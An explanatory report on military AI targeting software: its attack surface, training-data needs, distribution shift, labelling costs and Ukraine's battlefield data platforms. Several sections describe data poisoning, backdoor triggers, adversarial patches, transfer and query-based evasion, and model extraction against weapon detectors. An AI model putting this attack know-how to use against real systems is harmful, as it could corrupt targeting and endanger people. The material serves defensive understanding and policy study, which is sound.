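# Security and training data of military AI: hacking, data poisoning and the data needs of combat autonomy

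## What is military AI software, and where can it be attacked?

Military AI software interprets sensor data, or steers a weapon or vehicle, using patterns learned from examples rather than rules written by a programmer. Armed forces use it to find vehicles in drone footage, navigate where satellite signals fail, guide a munition over its last few hundred metres and merge reports from many sensors into one map. It runs on ordinary computers, so an enemy can try to hack it like any other software. It also depends on large collections of data, and an enemy who corrupts that data, or alters the scene in front of the camera, may change what the weapon does without touching its code.

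### Combat autonomy and its separate tasks

Combat autonomy is a weapon or vehicle's ability to navigate, find targets or fight without continuous human control. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the term "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and that people routinely confuse it with related terms.

Combat autonomy involves several tasks. Suppose a small drone with a camera, a cheap chip and an explosive charge is sent to find enemy vehicles. It has to navigate, which means knowing where it is and holding a course. It has to detect that part of the camera image contains an object, and classify that object as, say, a truck rather than a shed. It has to track the truck from one video frame to the next while both of them move. Then a person or a program has to choose the truck as a target, and the drone has to attack by steering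 into it. Detecting and classifying targets with software is known in the military as automatic target recognition. For camera images, the software is usually an object detector, a model that marks where objects are in an image and names each one.

A drone can have software for one of these tasks but not for another. An AI drone programmer with Ukraine's National Guard, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, calls the present state "task-level autonomy": automatic tracking, assisted navigation, terminal guidance and locking on by camera. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from June 2025, explains that narrow functions are easier to put on a drone because models for predictable, specific jobs need little processing power or memory. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center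 for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says that no one has fielded end-to-end autonomy on the drone itself, and that Russia has come closest with its V2U drone. The same paper later describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems", an example of how even specialists use the term loosely.

US policy classifies weapons by whether an operator chooses the target. In Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense (2023) defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further operator input. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only what an operator has selected, even if software finds the candidates, ranks them, times the shot and homes in. If the operator taps a truck on the screen and the drone flies the last 500 metres alone, the drone is semi-autonomous. If the operator sends it to attack any tank of a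 certain model, it is autonomous, because a model of tank does not count as a "specific target group" under the directive. The distinction also matters for security, because nobody has to look at the tank before the drone attacks, so a mistake by the object detector can lead straight to an attack. CSIS reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published one.

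Much of the pressure to make drones autonomous comes from the vulnerability of their radio links. Most drones need a continuous link to a pilot, and electronic warfare (jamming, deceiving or exploiting radio, radar and navigation signals) can cut it. In Ukraine, according to Breaking Defense (2025), AI guidance takes over for the last 100 to 1,000 metres, so a drone can finish its attack after losing the link. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of strikes from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. The study relies on interviews with Ukrainian officers and officials and with manufacturers, who have products to sell, so these figures are practitioners' estimates rather than trial results. They also applied to only a small minority of drones. Of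 the nearly 2 million that Kyiv put on contract in 2024, only 10,000 definitely used AI guidance, according to Breaking Defense.

Some military AI software runs on the ground. CSIS describes a layer of command software above individual drones that merges feeds, assigns tasks and tracks whose drone is where. Ukraine's version, Delta, takes in drone video, commercial satellite images, acoustic sensor data, electronic warfare feeds and reports that civilians send through a chatbot. False information could enter through any of these inputs.

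### How the drone learns to find a vehicle

The drone's object detector is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called model weights. To train it, its developers collect images of roads, fields and villages. People then draw a box around every vehicle and add the correct label, such as "truck" or "tank". These images and labels are the training data.

During training, a program runs an image through the function and measures the error between the output and the label with a formula called the loss. It then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this a very large number of times. In symbols, training searches for the weights *θ* that minimize the sum of the losses *L*(*f*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*x*), *y*) over all the training images, where *f* is the function, *x* an image and *y* its label. The weights come to reflect whatever separates tanks from trucks in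 those images, including accidental differences, because nobody writes a rule that tanks have tracks. If every tank in the collection stood in snow, snow may come to count as evidence of a tank.

The developers then test the model on images they held back from training, freeze the weights and copy them to the drone's chip. Inference is the use of the finished model. The drone usually learns nothing in flight. It applies the same weights to every new frame and produces boxes, names and confidence scores.

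Models trained on data can fail even when no one attacks them. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes "brittleness", an often rapid fall in performance outside the conditions of the training data, sometimes because of changes that a person would think irrelevant. For example, a targeting model trained in forest may misidentify vehicles in desert. Such a gap between training and use is called distribution shift. The paper treats brittleness as one of the differences between AI weapons and older automated ones such as Israel's Harpy, a radar-seeking munition of the late 1980s whose simple tracking functions behave predictably. An enemy who discovers where a model is brittle can try to create those conditions deliberately.

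### The path from sensor to weapon, and eight places to attack it

Data and software pass through many people and machines before the detector reaches the drone. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) lays out an example of the whole path. It was a March 2025 briefing for DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, which was starting a programme to test military AI by attacking it.

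The vehicle-finding drone gets its model in roughly these steps. Cameras and other sensors record the battlefield. A data pipeline takes in the recordings, stores them and curates them, which means selecting and cleaning them. Labelling also happens at this stage. Developers train a model on the resulting data, evaluate it, and package its weights with the software that runs them. The package goes to a kind of catalogue that Bastian calls a "model market". A sender then transmits it to a receiver on the weapon, where a self-contained software unit runs the model on live sensor data and passes the output to other modules, such as steering.

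Bastian marks eight attack points on this path. In the last one, a backdoor is hidden behaviour, planted during training, that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, and an adversarial patch is a printed or painted pattern computed to confuse an image model. The drone examples in the table are hypothetical.

| | Where the attack lands | What it could mean for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The filmed scene, before training | The enemy changes how its vehicles look while drones are gathering footage, and misleading images enter the training data |
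| 2 | The sensor | Someone interferes with the camera itself, for instance by dazzling it |
| 3 | The feed from sensor to data store | Someone corrupts footage on its way to the archive |
| 4 | The database | An intruder adds, removes or relabels stored images |
| 5 | The model | An intruder or a dishonest supplier alters the weights |
| 6 | The feed into the finished model | Live video reaches the detector late or degraded |
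| 7 | The finished model's outputs | Someone probes a captured drone to learn how its model works or to recreate its training data |
| 8 | The scene in use | A vehicle carries a backdoor trigger or an adversarial patch |

The attacks require very different levels of access. An attacker has to break into a database to relabel its images, but an army can change the look of its own vehicles without access to any computer.

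The path is also less linear than the table suggests. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, shows it as a loop in which data from operations is used for continuous or periodic retraining. Battlefield drones fit this pattern well. CSIS reports that target recognition models in Ukraine need continuous updates with real footage because each side keeps changing its methods of evasion. A disguised truck may therefore fool today's model and then appear, possibly mislabeled, in the training data for the next one.

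According to Bastian, adversarial AI attacks had "not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" as of March 2025, and most academic work ignored both attacks that could be carried out in the physical world and the full system around the model. Bastian argued that the absence of known failures was little evidence that the risk was low, because no red teams (friendly teams that look for weaknesses) were attacking these systems under operational conditions.

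### Four attacks particular to machine learning

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, provides the standard terms for attacks on learned models. It sorts attacks by stage (training or deployment) and by the attacker's goal. Attacks on availability make the system slow or useless, attacks on integrity make it produce the outputs the attacker wants, and attacks on privacy leak information about the model or its data. Four kinds of attack matter most for the drone.

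Data poisoning means corrupting training data so that the trained model misbehaves. The attacker may want a detector that is worse at everything, one that fails on a few chosen targets, or one with a backdoor, so that it finds every truck except those with a certain mark on the roof. For a backdoor to work, the attacker must get poisoned examples into the training data and later make the trigger appear in front of the camera. NIST knows of no other attack in the literature that requires both. The second step is easy for an army, since it can paint its own trucks. Getting the examples into the training data is harder, though not every method requires a break-in or control over the labels. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker supplies only the altered images, and somebody else labels them correctly. An enemy who manipulates the scene that a drone films would be in a similar position.

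Model poisoning is similar to data poisoning, but the attacker alters the model's weights directly, probably through the supply chain. NIST warns that organisations become more vulnerable as they rely on models trained by others, and CSIS reports that Ukrainian engineers increasingly build on open-source software and existing computer vision models to save time and money.

An evasion attack changes the input to a trained model so that the model makes a mistake. The weights *θ* stay fixed, and the attacker looks for a small change *δ* to the image *x* that makes *f*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*x* + *δ*) the wrong answer. To find how to adjust each pixel, the attacker can use the same calculation that developers use to adjust each weight during training. Researchers measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the model makes the error the attacker wanted. In a digital image,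 the change can be too faint for a person to notice. A pattern on a real vehicle is harder to make work, because it must survive changes of distance, angle and light and the limits of the camera. NIST notes that object detectors are also harder to attack than models that only label a whole image, because the attacker has to defeat many candidate boxes at different scales.

In model theft, an attacker tries to obtain the model itself. The method specific to machine learning, which NIST calls model extraction, is to submit inputs, record the outputs and infer information about the model's design or weights. An attacker can also copy the weights from a captured chip. Ukrainian firms encrypt their onboard software to protect against this, which CSIS says is justified because an adversary can replicate a drone's hardware within weeks. Encryption alone does not prevent model extraction, since someone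 could still hold pictures in front of a working drone and note which ones it locks on to.

The last of the four attacks tries to extract information about the training data. Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in the training set. Property inference estimates characteristics of the whole set, and reconstruction tries to recover its contents. In civilian use, the concern is that these attacks could leak medical records. A military could similarly learn which of its vehicles the other side has photographed, and in what terrain, and therefore where the other side's detector is likely to be weak. This is an analogy from civilian research, and no public case involving a weapon supports it yet.

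### How this differs from hacking and jamming

Ordinary hacking exploits faulty code, stolen passwords or careless settings, and electronic warfare exploits signals. The four attacks above exploit the way a model's behaviour depends on statistical patterns in data. A programmer can close a hole in faulty code by correcting the bug, but an evasion attack can succeed even when every line of code works as intended. Cryptographers can prove some of their methods secure under stated conditions, but NIST points out that the widely used machine learning algorithms have no such proofs. Developers adopt many defences because they seem to work, and later attacks may defeat them.

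In practice the categories mix. Bastian classifies an attack by the means it uses and by what it disrupts. A jammer that cuts the pilot's link is electronic warfare in both respects, while a printed patch that hides a truck from the detector is an AI attack in both. An intruder who breaks into a server and swaps "truck" for "tank" in the labels has used hacking to get an AI effect, and Bastian says a military AI red team must be able to produce that combination too. Kiribuchi and colleagues add another hybrid that the NIST taxonomy leaves out, code injection, in which a model file can carry a malicious program.

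Officials have been slower to separate these causes in their definitions. The Department of Defense directive lists enemy cyberattacks, supply chain infiltration, jamming, spoofing (feeding a receiver false signals) and decoys among the reasons a weapon may fail. It does not name poisoned data or adversarial patterns, although the catch-all "other enemy countermeasures" would cover them.

### What the attacker knows

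The success of these attacks depends heavily on what the attacker knows about the target, so a reported success rate means little without that information. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the target, including its training data and design. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no knowledge and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. NIST uses "gray-box" for everything in between, such as knowing a model's design but not its weights. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to see how a system performs against the strongest possible attacker.

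Keeping a model's internal details secret protects it less than one might expect. According to NIST, an attacker who can query the model can typically use recent methods to find an input that evades it in fewer than 1,000 attempts. An attacker can also train a substitute model, use full knowledge of it to compute an attack, and then try that attack on the real model. Such attacks often work on both models, a property known as transferability, apparently because models trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between classes.

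It is less clear how far this applies to weapons. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind because they go through interfaces built for normal use, such as a company's online service. A drone in flight offers no such interface, and the enemy sees little beyond whether it attacks. An enemy who captured a working drone, however, could test it at length. Reliance on open-source models also helps the attacker, because an enemy who can guess which public model a developer started from already has partial, or gray-box, knowledge of the system.

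Real attackers may use simpler methods. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector for phishing websites, in which researchers reviewed 4,600 samples that the software had marked as uncertain and identified 100 as adversarial. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images without computing which changes would fool the detector.

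## How much data does it take to train a weapon to recognise targets?

The amount of data needed depends on how varied the conditions of use are and how many mistakes the user can accept. Published figures differ by a factor of a hundred or more. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Training one of its algorithms might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project. The defence analyst Carol Kuntz (2025) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and War* that image recognition algorithms have often used millions.

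### Why one kind of vehicle needs so many pictures

A person who has seen a tank from the side can usually recognise one from above. An object detector may not, because it has learned only the patterns in its training images, and a tank looks different from every direction. At twice the distance, the tank covers a quarter as many pixels. An infrared camera shows its heat rather than its paint. Snow, leaves, smoke, mud, a camouflage net or a missing turret also changes how it looks.

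Each added condition multiplies the number of combinations. For example, 20 types of vehicle seen from eight directions, at three distances, in four seasons, by day and by night, and in three states (in the open, camouflaged and damaged) make 11,520 combinations. Ten images of each would come to 115,200, all from one type of camera. Developers do not need every combination, because a model can apply some of what it learned from one vehicle to another, but it is hard to know in advance how much will carry over.

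Military collections also cover the combinations very unevenly. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, published by Defense One, cites work by Missy Cummings, a researcher and former naval aviator who traces brittleness to training data with too much from one vantage point and too little from others. Armed forces may have plenty of overhead imagery and very little else, because nobody needed other views before. Developers of driverless cars can film more streets, but armed forces cannot easily photograph a Russian or Chinese missile launcher from all sides. Some developers of military systems fill the gaps with artificial images.

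The rarest cases often matter most, and an average score can hide failures on them. If one test image in a hundred shows a camouflaged tank, a detector that misses every one of those tanks and gets everything else right still scores 99%. At the front, however, targets may usually be camouflaged. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told Military Times in 2026 that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets, "because they are all still camouflaged".

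Reports from the war also disagree about recognition range. CSIS gives an average of 1 km in combat and up to 2 km in the best conditions. A Ukrainian manufacturer cited by the Institute for the Study of War said in May 2025 that the cameras on small piloted attack drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres. Different cameras and targets could explain the gap, so a single range figure means little without the conditions it applies to.

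### How error falls as the dataset grows

Researchers have found a fairly regular relation between the number of training examples and the error of the finished model:

*error* = *a* · *n*<sup>−*b*</sup>

Here *n* is the number of examples, *a* is a constant that depends on the problem, and *b* determines how quickly error falls as examples are added. The usual source for this power law is *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), by Hestness and colleagues, who trained models on datasets of different sizes in machine translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition. Error followed a power law in all four. Earlier theory had mostly predicted that *b* would be 0.5 or 1, but Hestness and colleagues found that developers have to measure it for each problem.

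If *b* is 0.3, for example, ten times the data multiplies the error by 10<sup>−0.3</sup>, or about one half. A detector that makes errors on 20% of test images after training on 10,000 examples would need 100,000 to reach 10% and a million to reach 5%. These figures depend heavily on *b*. Halving the error would take four times the data if *b* were 0.5, but about a thousand times if it were 0.1.

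A developer can estimate *b* by training on small portions of a dataset, plotting the errors and extending the curve. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) describes a way to predict error from the size of the model and the dataset, and *A Probabilistic Method to Predict Classifier Accuracy on Larger Datasets* (2023) describes one that uses a small pilot set. Such predictions could show a military buyer whether another year of collecting data is worth the money.

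The curve is least reliable for small datasets. Hestness and colleagues found that models trained on very few examples do little better than guessing, and that error begins to follow the power law only once the dataset is large enough. Forty photographs of a new air defence vehicle may not be enough. Researchers also disagree about the exact shape of the curve, and some fit one formula to small datasets and another to large ones. Most importantly, the law describes error on test images that resemble the training images, so it cannot be used to predict performance under distribution shift.

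### What it costs to label the data

A 20-minute drone flight filmed at 30 frames a second yields 36,000 frames. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so developers might label only one per second, or 1,200 in all. If each frame takes a minute to label, this would take 20 hours, compared with 600 hours for all the frames.

At about one minute per image, one person needs about four working weeks to label 10,000 images. The largest archives are too large to label by hand. OCHI, a Ukrainian system that stores drone video, had collected 2 million hours by December 2024, according to Reuters' *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models*. Labelling one frame per second of that video would take about 120 million hours. Developers therefore have to select footage and let existing models suggest bounding boxes, which people then correct.

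Accuracy is as much of a problem as time. Manson told The Wire China that Maven's early volunteers from the armed services labelled images inconsistently, and that some got so fed up they scrawled expletives on them. Maven then tried a series of companies, with mixed results. Volunteers and private firms also shared the work in Ukraine, where, CSIS reports, the defence ministry's Avengers team wrote common rules covering such things as image resolution and season. Without such rules, one person may label a burnt-out tank "tank" while another leaves it out, and the model is trained on both.

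The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which oversees part of Maven, now pays companies to label data. It hired Scale AI for a year in July 2024, according to NGA's *Contract Announcements*. Two months later, NGA (2024) invited bids for its largest labelling contract so far, worth up to $708 million over as many as seven years. Enabled Intelligence, an AI start-up, won it in September 2025 (Washington Technology, *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract*, 2025). The maximum averages about $100 million a year over seven years, but actual spending may be lower, and the contract covers other programmes besides Maven.

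### When the battlefield differs from the training data

Distribution shift can arise in several different ways. In one of Kuntz's hypothetical examples, analysts train a model to find Russian camps using pictures of exercises, all taken in winter when the trees are bare. The invasion comes in spring, when leaves on the trees and better camouflage on the tanks make the same targets look different.

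In another example, the share of suspect objects changes between training and use. Soldiers label everyday items as suspect or harmless, mainly in villages full of guerrillas, so they mark many as suspect. The model is then used in a village with hardly any guerrillas. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose it flags 90% of suspect items and mistakenly flags 10% of harmless ones. Its flags are right 90% of the time where half of all items are suspect, but only about 16% of the time where 2% are, even though its error rates are the same. Kuntz warns that a tired or inexperienced unit acting on such flags could kill people.

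The meaning of an object can change too. A model may recognise Russian-made tanks perfectly and still be dangerous where both sides drive them. If an army starts moving troops in school buses, users can no longer infer from the label "school bus" that a vehicle is civilian.

The best-known measured case is a US Air Force test in 2021. According to Defense One, Major General Daniel Simpson said that an experimental program had learned from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly above. It was right perhaps 25% of the time, yet "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". The sensor, angle and number of missiles all changed at once, so the result does not show which change caused the errors. The false confidence is more worrying than the errors, because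 an operator who relies on the confidence score gets no warning of them. A model computes its confidence from the same weights as its answer, and a high score may mean little when the input is unlike anything in training.

Maven's models lost accuracy in operational use. *Point, click, destroy* reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30% in the Philippines, where people stood in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Manson told The Wire China that detection scores fell to between 10 and 30% in Ukraine. The models could not recognise objects in snow. They also could not tell an intact tank from one whose turret had been blown off, so they were no use for judging whether a strike had worked. Scores began to recover after Maven's staff collected new satellite images and had the suppliers retrain the models, which is good evidence that much of the problem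 was in the data. But retraining took time, which an army may not have in the first days of a war.

Weather can have a similar effect, even within the same country. According to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited in the same Military Times report, Maven's accuracy was about 60% overall, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's figure fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of the Bloomberg report, adds that Maven's training data emphasised deserts.

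All these figures come from officials and journalists rather than published test reports, and "accuracy" may not mean the same thing in each. It could be the share of real objects that the software found, or the share of its detections that were correct. Software can score well on the first measure and still produce many false detections. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven still produced ten false detections per square kilometre long after its introduction in Ukraine. Over an area of 10 by 10 kilometres, people would have a thousand of them to reject. The figures are nevertheless consistent in direction, and they agree with the Modern War Institute (2026) at West Point, which concludes that such algorithms are reliable only in environments consistent with their training.

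Distribution shift also limits how useful one army's data is to another. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study of Ukrainian autonomy, told Reuters that Ukraine's footage is valuable for training to fight Russia. But US officials and drone makers would rather have data for a possible war with China in the Pacific than "a lot of footage of Ukrainian fields and forests".

The United States has been collecting that data itself. In 2023, according to Manson, it began a large effort to gather images of Chinese vessels. Maven's staff later showed the country's most senior officer a model that could recognise a Chinese destroyer, but accuracy is still lower than they want. On a boat with a single camera, a drop of sea spray can interrupt tracking. When the team tried to build a model for finding submarines, it learned that the hard drives on the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft were wiped after every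 mission, so some useful data had never been kept.

### How quickly the data ages

Conditions can also diverge from the training data while the weapon stays in the same place, which Kuntz calls "drift". This happened in Ukraine within months of the 2022 invasion. According to CSIS, the volunteers who later became the Avengers team trained their first models on footage from fixed cameras along main roads, where Russian columns were passing. When Russian forces left the north of the country, vehicles stopped driving freely past the cameras, and both the footage and the models lost much of their value. The team switched to drone video, which showed vehicles at different angles, sizes and resolutions.

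Models also need new data when new equipment appears. Ukraine's Zvook network listens for drones and missiles with microphones, and its team needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type to train the model on its sound. The team then updates all the stations remotely. Until then, the network may not recognise the new weapon. Collecting enough images of a vehicle probably takes longer, because a drone's engine sounds much the same from day to day, while a tank looks different under a net, a cage or snow. CSIS gives no figure for how much accuracy a target recognition model loses per month without updates.

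An enemy can also choose when to make the defender's training data out of date. Kuntz imagines a missile that always swerves right in tests, so that the defender's model learns to predict that move. Just before the war, the enemy reprograms the missile to swerve left, and the data the defender spent years collecting would then make its defence worse.

Some businesses manage drift by measuring how far new inputs differ from the training data, and by replacing the oldest data at a fixed rate. Kuntz recommends that the military adopt such methods. But age alone would be a poor guide for a target detector, because last winter's images are among the older ones by July and will be needed again in December. Retraining also carries a risk if developers label only the footage in which the old model detected something, because the vehicles it missed never enter the new training set. Kuntz describes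 a similar feedback loop in internet search, where users' clicks push the pages they already favour further up the results.

Kuntz argues that a vehicle with the shape, metal content and heat signature of a Russian tank probably is one, so a dataset with several kinds of sensor reading for each vehicle should stay accurate for longer than photographs alone. This is plausible because paint and foliage change a photograph more easily than they change the metal underneath, but Kuntz acknowledges that nobody has shown it systematically.

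### Very large datasets or small models retrained often

The power law is the best argument for collecting as much data as possible. NDU Press (2026), the publisher of the US National Defense University, notes that machine learning models can use very large datasets in a way that traditional statistical models cannot. A large archive is also more likely to contain rare cases, such as a tank under a net or a truck in fog. Oleksandr Dmitriev, OCHI's founder, told Reuters that an AI given 2 million hours of video "will become something supernatural". He offered no test result, and was discussing the archive with interested foreign governments at the time.

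Ukrainian developers, by contrast, mostly train small models on small datasets and retrain them often, according to CSIS. They do this partly because cheap drones have limited computing power and partly for accuracy. CSIS reports that the Avengers team found several specialised models, each trained for one kind of drone footage or for satellite images, much more accurate than one model for everything. This finding comes from operational experience, without published scores, so it does not show how large the advantage was or whether a bigger general model would have been as accurate. Maven moved in a similar direction. *Point, click, destroy* reports that its staff cut more than 1,500 algorithms to two dozen for use in Ukraine.

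A rough calculation shows how a small dataset from the right environment can produce a more accurate model than a large one from elsewhere. In the earlier illustration, 10,000 images give a 20% error rate and a million give 5%. Suppose moving to a new environment adds 40 percentage points, about what Maven lost in accuracy between Afghanistan and the Philippines. A model trained on a million desert images would then have a 45% error rate in the jungle, compared with 20% for a model trained on 10,000 jungle images. More desert images could lower the first model's error to 40% at best.

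The two approaches conflict less than they seem to. CSIS says that the Avengers team draws its small training sets from a large common one, which it calls a "universal military data set". A manufacturer can ask for footage that matches its own drone's altitude, camera and resolution, and train on that alone. The size of the collection makes it possible to assemble such a subset quickly. The team also keeps a separate set of test images, never used in training, that shows tanks in different colours, under camouflage, in bushes and behind anti-drone nets. Testing on these images can reveal whether a model scores well only on easy pictures.

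Each round of retraining needs new footage, labels, computing power and a way to deliver the new weights. In the U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*, officials describe a plan for soldiers and developers to adjust models in the field, starting from a common foundation. They also concede that storage and computing power, almost unlimited at headquarters, are scarce "down at the foxhole". Kuntz goes further and suggests that units in a fast-changing battle should ideally be able to build a new dataset and train a model on the spot, but they do not yet have the equipment and analytical tools to do so.

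### Can the Pentagon predict how accurate a model will be?

Kuntz mainly argues that the Department of Defense lacks the tools to predict the accuracy of its algorithms. Kuntz distinguishes accuracy from robustness, which a single test score tends not to separate. Soldiers in the field need to know a model's accuracy, meaning whether it will identify this enemy's tanks, and only those, in today's battle. Commanders planning an operation need to know its robustness, meaning whether a model that worked in the past will work in a future battle whose conditions they cannot fully specify.

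The power law can predict a model's error after ten times as much training, provided that the test images still resemble the training images. A commander needs a prediction for conditions that may differ from the training images, and there is no comparable formula for that. Kuntz therefore wants numerical measures of robustness together with plain descriptions of what each model assumes, so that an officer can notice, for example, that a detector trained on Russian tanks is about to be used to support an ally who drives them. Kuntz also wants commanders to be able to require a higher confidence score before an attack when civilians are near. The Air Force test points to a weakness in that proposal, because a model that is wrong three times in four while reporting 90% confidence could also pass a stricter threshold.

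Kuntz makes the charge because there is no public sign of department-wide measures, but acknowledges that individual programmes sometimes have excellent ones. Classified tools may exist. Still, Manson's account of Maven supports the concern. Maven's staff struggled to work out how to test an algorithm's accuracy, partly because they had no measurement of how well people did the same job. Kuntz concludes that the military should not use algorithms to identify targets in a firing network until it has developed and adopted the missing tools.

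## Where does battlefield training data come from, and who may use it?

Footage of enemy vehicles in combat is the best training data for a model that detects them, but few countries can collect it. Ukraine has done so on a large scale since 2022. In 2026 it began letting companies and allied governments train models on part of its collection, under rules intended to keep the images themselves in Ukraine's possession.

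### From live video to an archive

The team behind OCHI, a non-profit drone video system, built it in 2022 so that commanders could see the video from all nearby drone crews side by side on one screen. The team later realised that the recordings were worth keeping. By December 2024, according to Reuters, OCHI was taking in video from more than 15,000 crews, and its archive was growing by five or six terabytes a day. The archive's two million hours of video since the invasion average roughly 2,000 hours a day, so an hour takes up a little under three gigabytes, about the size of ordinary compressed video. Compression removes fine detail, which may matter when a truck covers only a few dozen pixels.

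OCHI's founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev, told Reuters that, in addition to finding targets, a model could use the footage to analyze the trajectories and angles at which weapons work best.

The Ministry of Defence has its own system, Avengers, which collects video from drones and surveillance cameras. The ministry would not describe it to Reuters in 2024, but had said earlier that Avengers spotted 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. That count may include the same vehicle several times.

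### Hours of video and labelled frames

An archive's length in hours is a poor guide to how much of it a developer can train on, because someone first has to choose frames and label the objects in them. The labelled collection behind Avengers Labs, the training platform of Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, holds 5 million frames, according to the ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. At 30 frames a second, they would make about 46 hours of continuous video. Taking one frame per second from OCHI's archive would produce 7.2 billion frames, more than a thousand times as many as the labelled collection holds.

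The 5 million frames are probably far more varied than 46 hours of continuous film. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said in March 2026 that they came from tens of thousands of combat flights, which suggests between 50 and 500 frames per flight. Most come from Delta, the military's command software, and the ministry keeps adding more. They show tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry, reconnaissance drones and Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia launches at Ukraine. The data comes from both daylight cameras and infrared sensors, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*.

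At one minute per image, labelling 5 million frames would take about 83,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for more than 40 people. Software that suggests bounding boxes would shorten this.

Two developers disagree about whether labels or the amount of footage matters more, and neither gave test results. An AI developer for Ukraine's National Guard, who goes by "Walrus", says in Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* that labelling data, cleaning it and training the model are the most expensive and slowest parts of the work. In his experience, good data and labels matter far more than a good model. Merlin Hipp, whose German company Lancelot Systems works in Ukraine, also credits consistent training, but puts more weight on volume and says his system learned from "millions" of videos.

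The best published evidence that the labelled frames are useful is the performance of the ministry's own detection software, which was trained on the Avengers Labs dataset. The software processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and, the ministry says, finds 70% of enemy targets in real time, by day and night. The 70% figure appeared in an announcement inviting companies to apply for access, which gave no rate of false detections and did not explain how the ministry counted missed targets. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the estimate by Aero Center's director that automatic targeting catches less than half, although he may have meant software on small drones.

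### The Brave1 Dataroom

In January 2026 Ukraine opened the Brave1 Dataroom, a separate platform focused on aerial targets. The Ministry of Defence set it up with several other state bodies and the US software company Palantir, and it runs on Palantir's products. According to the ministry's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*, the platform holds visual and thermal images of aerial targets, including Shahed drones, that service members collected in the war. Companies use these images to train and test software for interceptor drones, from detecting a target to steering into it.

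The narrow focus suits this job. Ruslan Prylypko of the Ukrainian drone group Aerorozvidka told CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis in Washington, that a company building a Shahed interceptor needs thousands of images of Shaheds from different angles and has no use for pictures of tanks or trenches. Another National Guard developer, "Jack", told Euromaidan Press that spotting a Shahed at long range and tracking a small quadcopter at 200 metres each need their own training and tests, as do thermal tracking at night and optical tracking by day.

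The Dataroom is open to Ukrainian developers who pass a security check. More than 100 companies had access by June 2026, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. The ministry says the datasets cover different weather, times of day and sensor types. It also says that real data makes recognition significantly more accurate, but gives no before-and-after scores.

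### Who may use Avengers Labs

Ukraine's cabinet created the legal basis for wider access on 12 March 2026, when it approved an experimental project to let partners train models for unmanned systems on battlefield data. Prime Minister Yulia Svyrydenko said that weapons manufacturers would work on a Ministry of Defence platform without direct access to sensitive databases (Interfax-Ukraine, *Cabinet launches project providing access to battlefield data*, 2026). In return, Ukraine expected to develop its own autonomous systems faster. It was unclear at the time whether Ukraine would also charge money (Macaulay, *How Ukraine is transforming its battlefield data*, 2026).

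In August the ministry announced that the first Ukrainian companies had signed licences for Avengers Labs. An applicant's owners and managers must have no ties to Russia, and the company must not own businesses there, be under sanctions or operate in occupied territory. The cabinet's resolution lists all the conditions. By late September more than 30 Ukrainian companies were using the platform, and three products tested on it were in use at the front, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Britain to test drone AI on Ukraine's Avengers Labs platform* (2026).

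Foreign governments joined over the same months:

| 2026 | Partner | What the partner gets |
|---|---|---|
| April | Germany | Data from Delta and other Ukrainian military systems, for training models |
| August to September | Britain | Access to Avengers Labs, with places for up to a dozen companies |
| November | Denmark | Access to Avengers Labs for the military's AI centre, possibly with Danish companies and research institutes later |

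Officials call Britain the first foreign partner, although Ukraine had announced the German agreement four months earlier, as Antoniuk (2026) notes in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*. Both can be true because Ukraine had shared combat data with allies before, but Britain was the first to get access to the training platform itself, according to Livingstone (2026) in *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*.

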